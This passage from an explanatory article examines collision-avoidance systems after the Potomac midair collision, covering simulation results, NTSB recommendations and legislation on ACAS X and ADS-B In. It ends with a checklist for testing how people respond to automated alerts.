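The NTSB asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to simulate the encounter with other equipment. The laboratory ran each case at least 100 times with varied sensor errors:

| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, present altitude limit | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
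| ACAS Xa on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| TCAS on the jet with the present limit, ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Risk more than 50% lower |

ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. The comparison shows that the altitude limit mattered more than the age of the software.

The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but always complied with resolution advisories, 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after any later one. If only 60% of crews complied in that situation, a 90% reduction would shrink to about 54%. The simulations also cover only one encounter, which is known to have ended badly. They don't measure how many crews would abandon safe landings because of new advisories at 300 feet, which matters most for the limit.

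The NTSB (2026) asks the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and to require retrofits on existing ones. On the altitude limits, it asks the FAA only to evaluate whether they can be lowered, and to require the change if it finds that safe. It also asks for spoken traffic advisories that state where the other aircraft is, and for ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the busiest airspace once the ACAS Xr standard exists.

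Another recommendation concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the crew. Most aircraft in busy airspace are required to broadcast but not to receive. The NTSB calculated that a display with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again 35 seconds before it. This would have given the crew much more time to look, but such a display does not advise a manoeuvre or coordinate with the other aircraft, so a busy crew must still find the traffic and choose a safe response.

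### What the FAA and Congress have done

The FAA acted quickly on the helicopter route. In March 2025 it removed the section near the runway and restricted the use of two runways during certain helicopter flights. This probably reduced that particular risk more than any new alert could, because it prevents the encounter. The agency has been slower on equipment. An FAA official supported a requirement for ADS-B In at the NTSB's hearing, but by November 2026 the agency had not imposed one.

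In February 2026, the House fell one vote short of passing the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously, but the House considered it under a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds of the votes, and the count was 264 to 133, as AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support days earlier, citing costs and security risks. Opponents in the House also objected that the bill dealt with only one of the NTSB's main recommendations and tied aviation to a single technology.

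In April the House passed its own, broader bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the bill would also require collision-prevention technology on military aircraft by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and some others. Victims' families argued that the technology was not ready to install, so operators would ask for waivers and Congress would delay the deadline. Their concern was reasonable, because no airline was yet flying with ACAS Xa and the standard for ACAS Xr was unfinished. ADS-B In was ready for many aircraft, but it would give crews only information.

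On 17 November 2026, two leading senators announced a compromise between the chambers. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026) reports that lawmakers had agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft but had not settled the terms for the military. Senator Ted Cruz expected the bill to pass before the end of the year. The military terms matter because one of the two aircraft that collided over the Potomac was military.

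### A checklist for any such system

The same measures apply to an airliner, a robotaxi fleet or an air-defence battery:

| What to measure | How to test it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of response times | Give alerts at unexpected moments during ordinary work | The share of people who answer within the response window, and how late the slowest are |
| Correct, absent and opposite responses | Compare each person's action with the instruction | Each share separately, and how often the danger was real |
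| Late vetoes | Have the person object at different moments, up to the point of no return | The latest moment at which a veto still works, and whether a half-finished action is worse than either alternative |
| Lost messages | Block single messages, long runs of them, and messages in one direction only | How often the machines choose incompatible actions, and whether the people involved can tell |
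| Load on the supervisor | Replay the busiest recorded hour, then an event that makes every machine ask for help at once | The longest wait and the number of requests that expire unanswered |

Tests with people can measure common failures but not very rare ones. If nobody fails in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. It takes 300 trials without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of people fail, and three million to show that fewer than one in a million do. Testers should therefore measure how people respond in a few hundred realistic trials and put the whole range of responses, including the wrong ones, into the simulation that estimates the risk.

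Testers also have to repeat the measurements after the system enters service, because people change how they respond as they get used to its alerts. TCAS and ACAS X make this fairly easy because they report every resolution advisory by radio. A robotaxi company or an army could keep similar records of each request, answer and override, but outsiders could check them only if the company or army released them.
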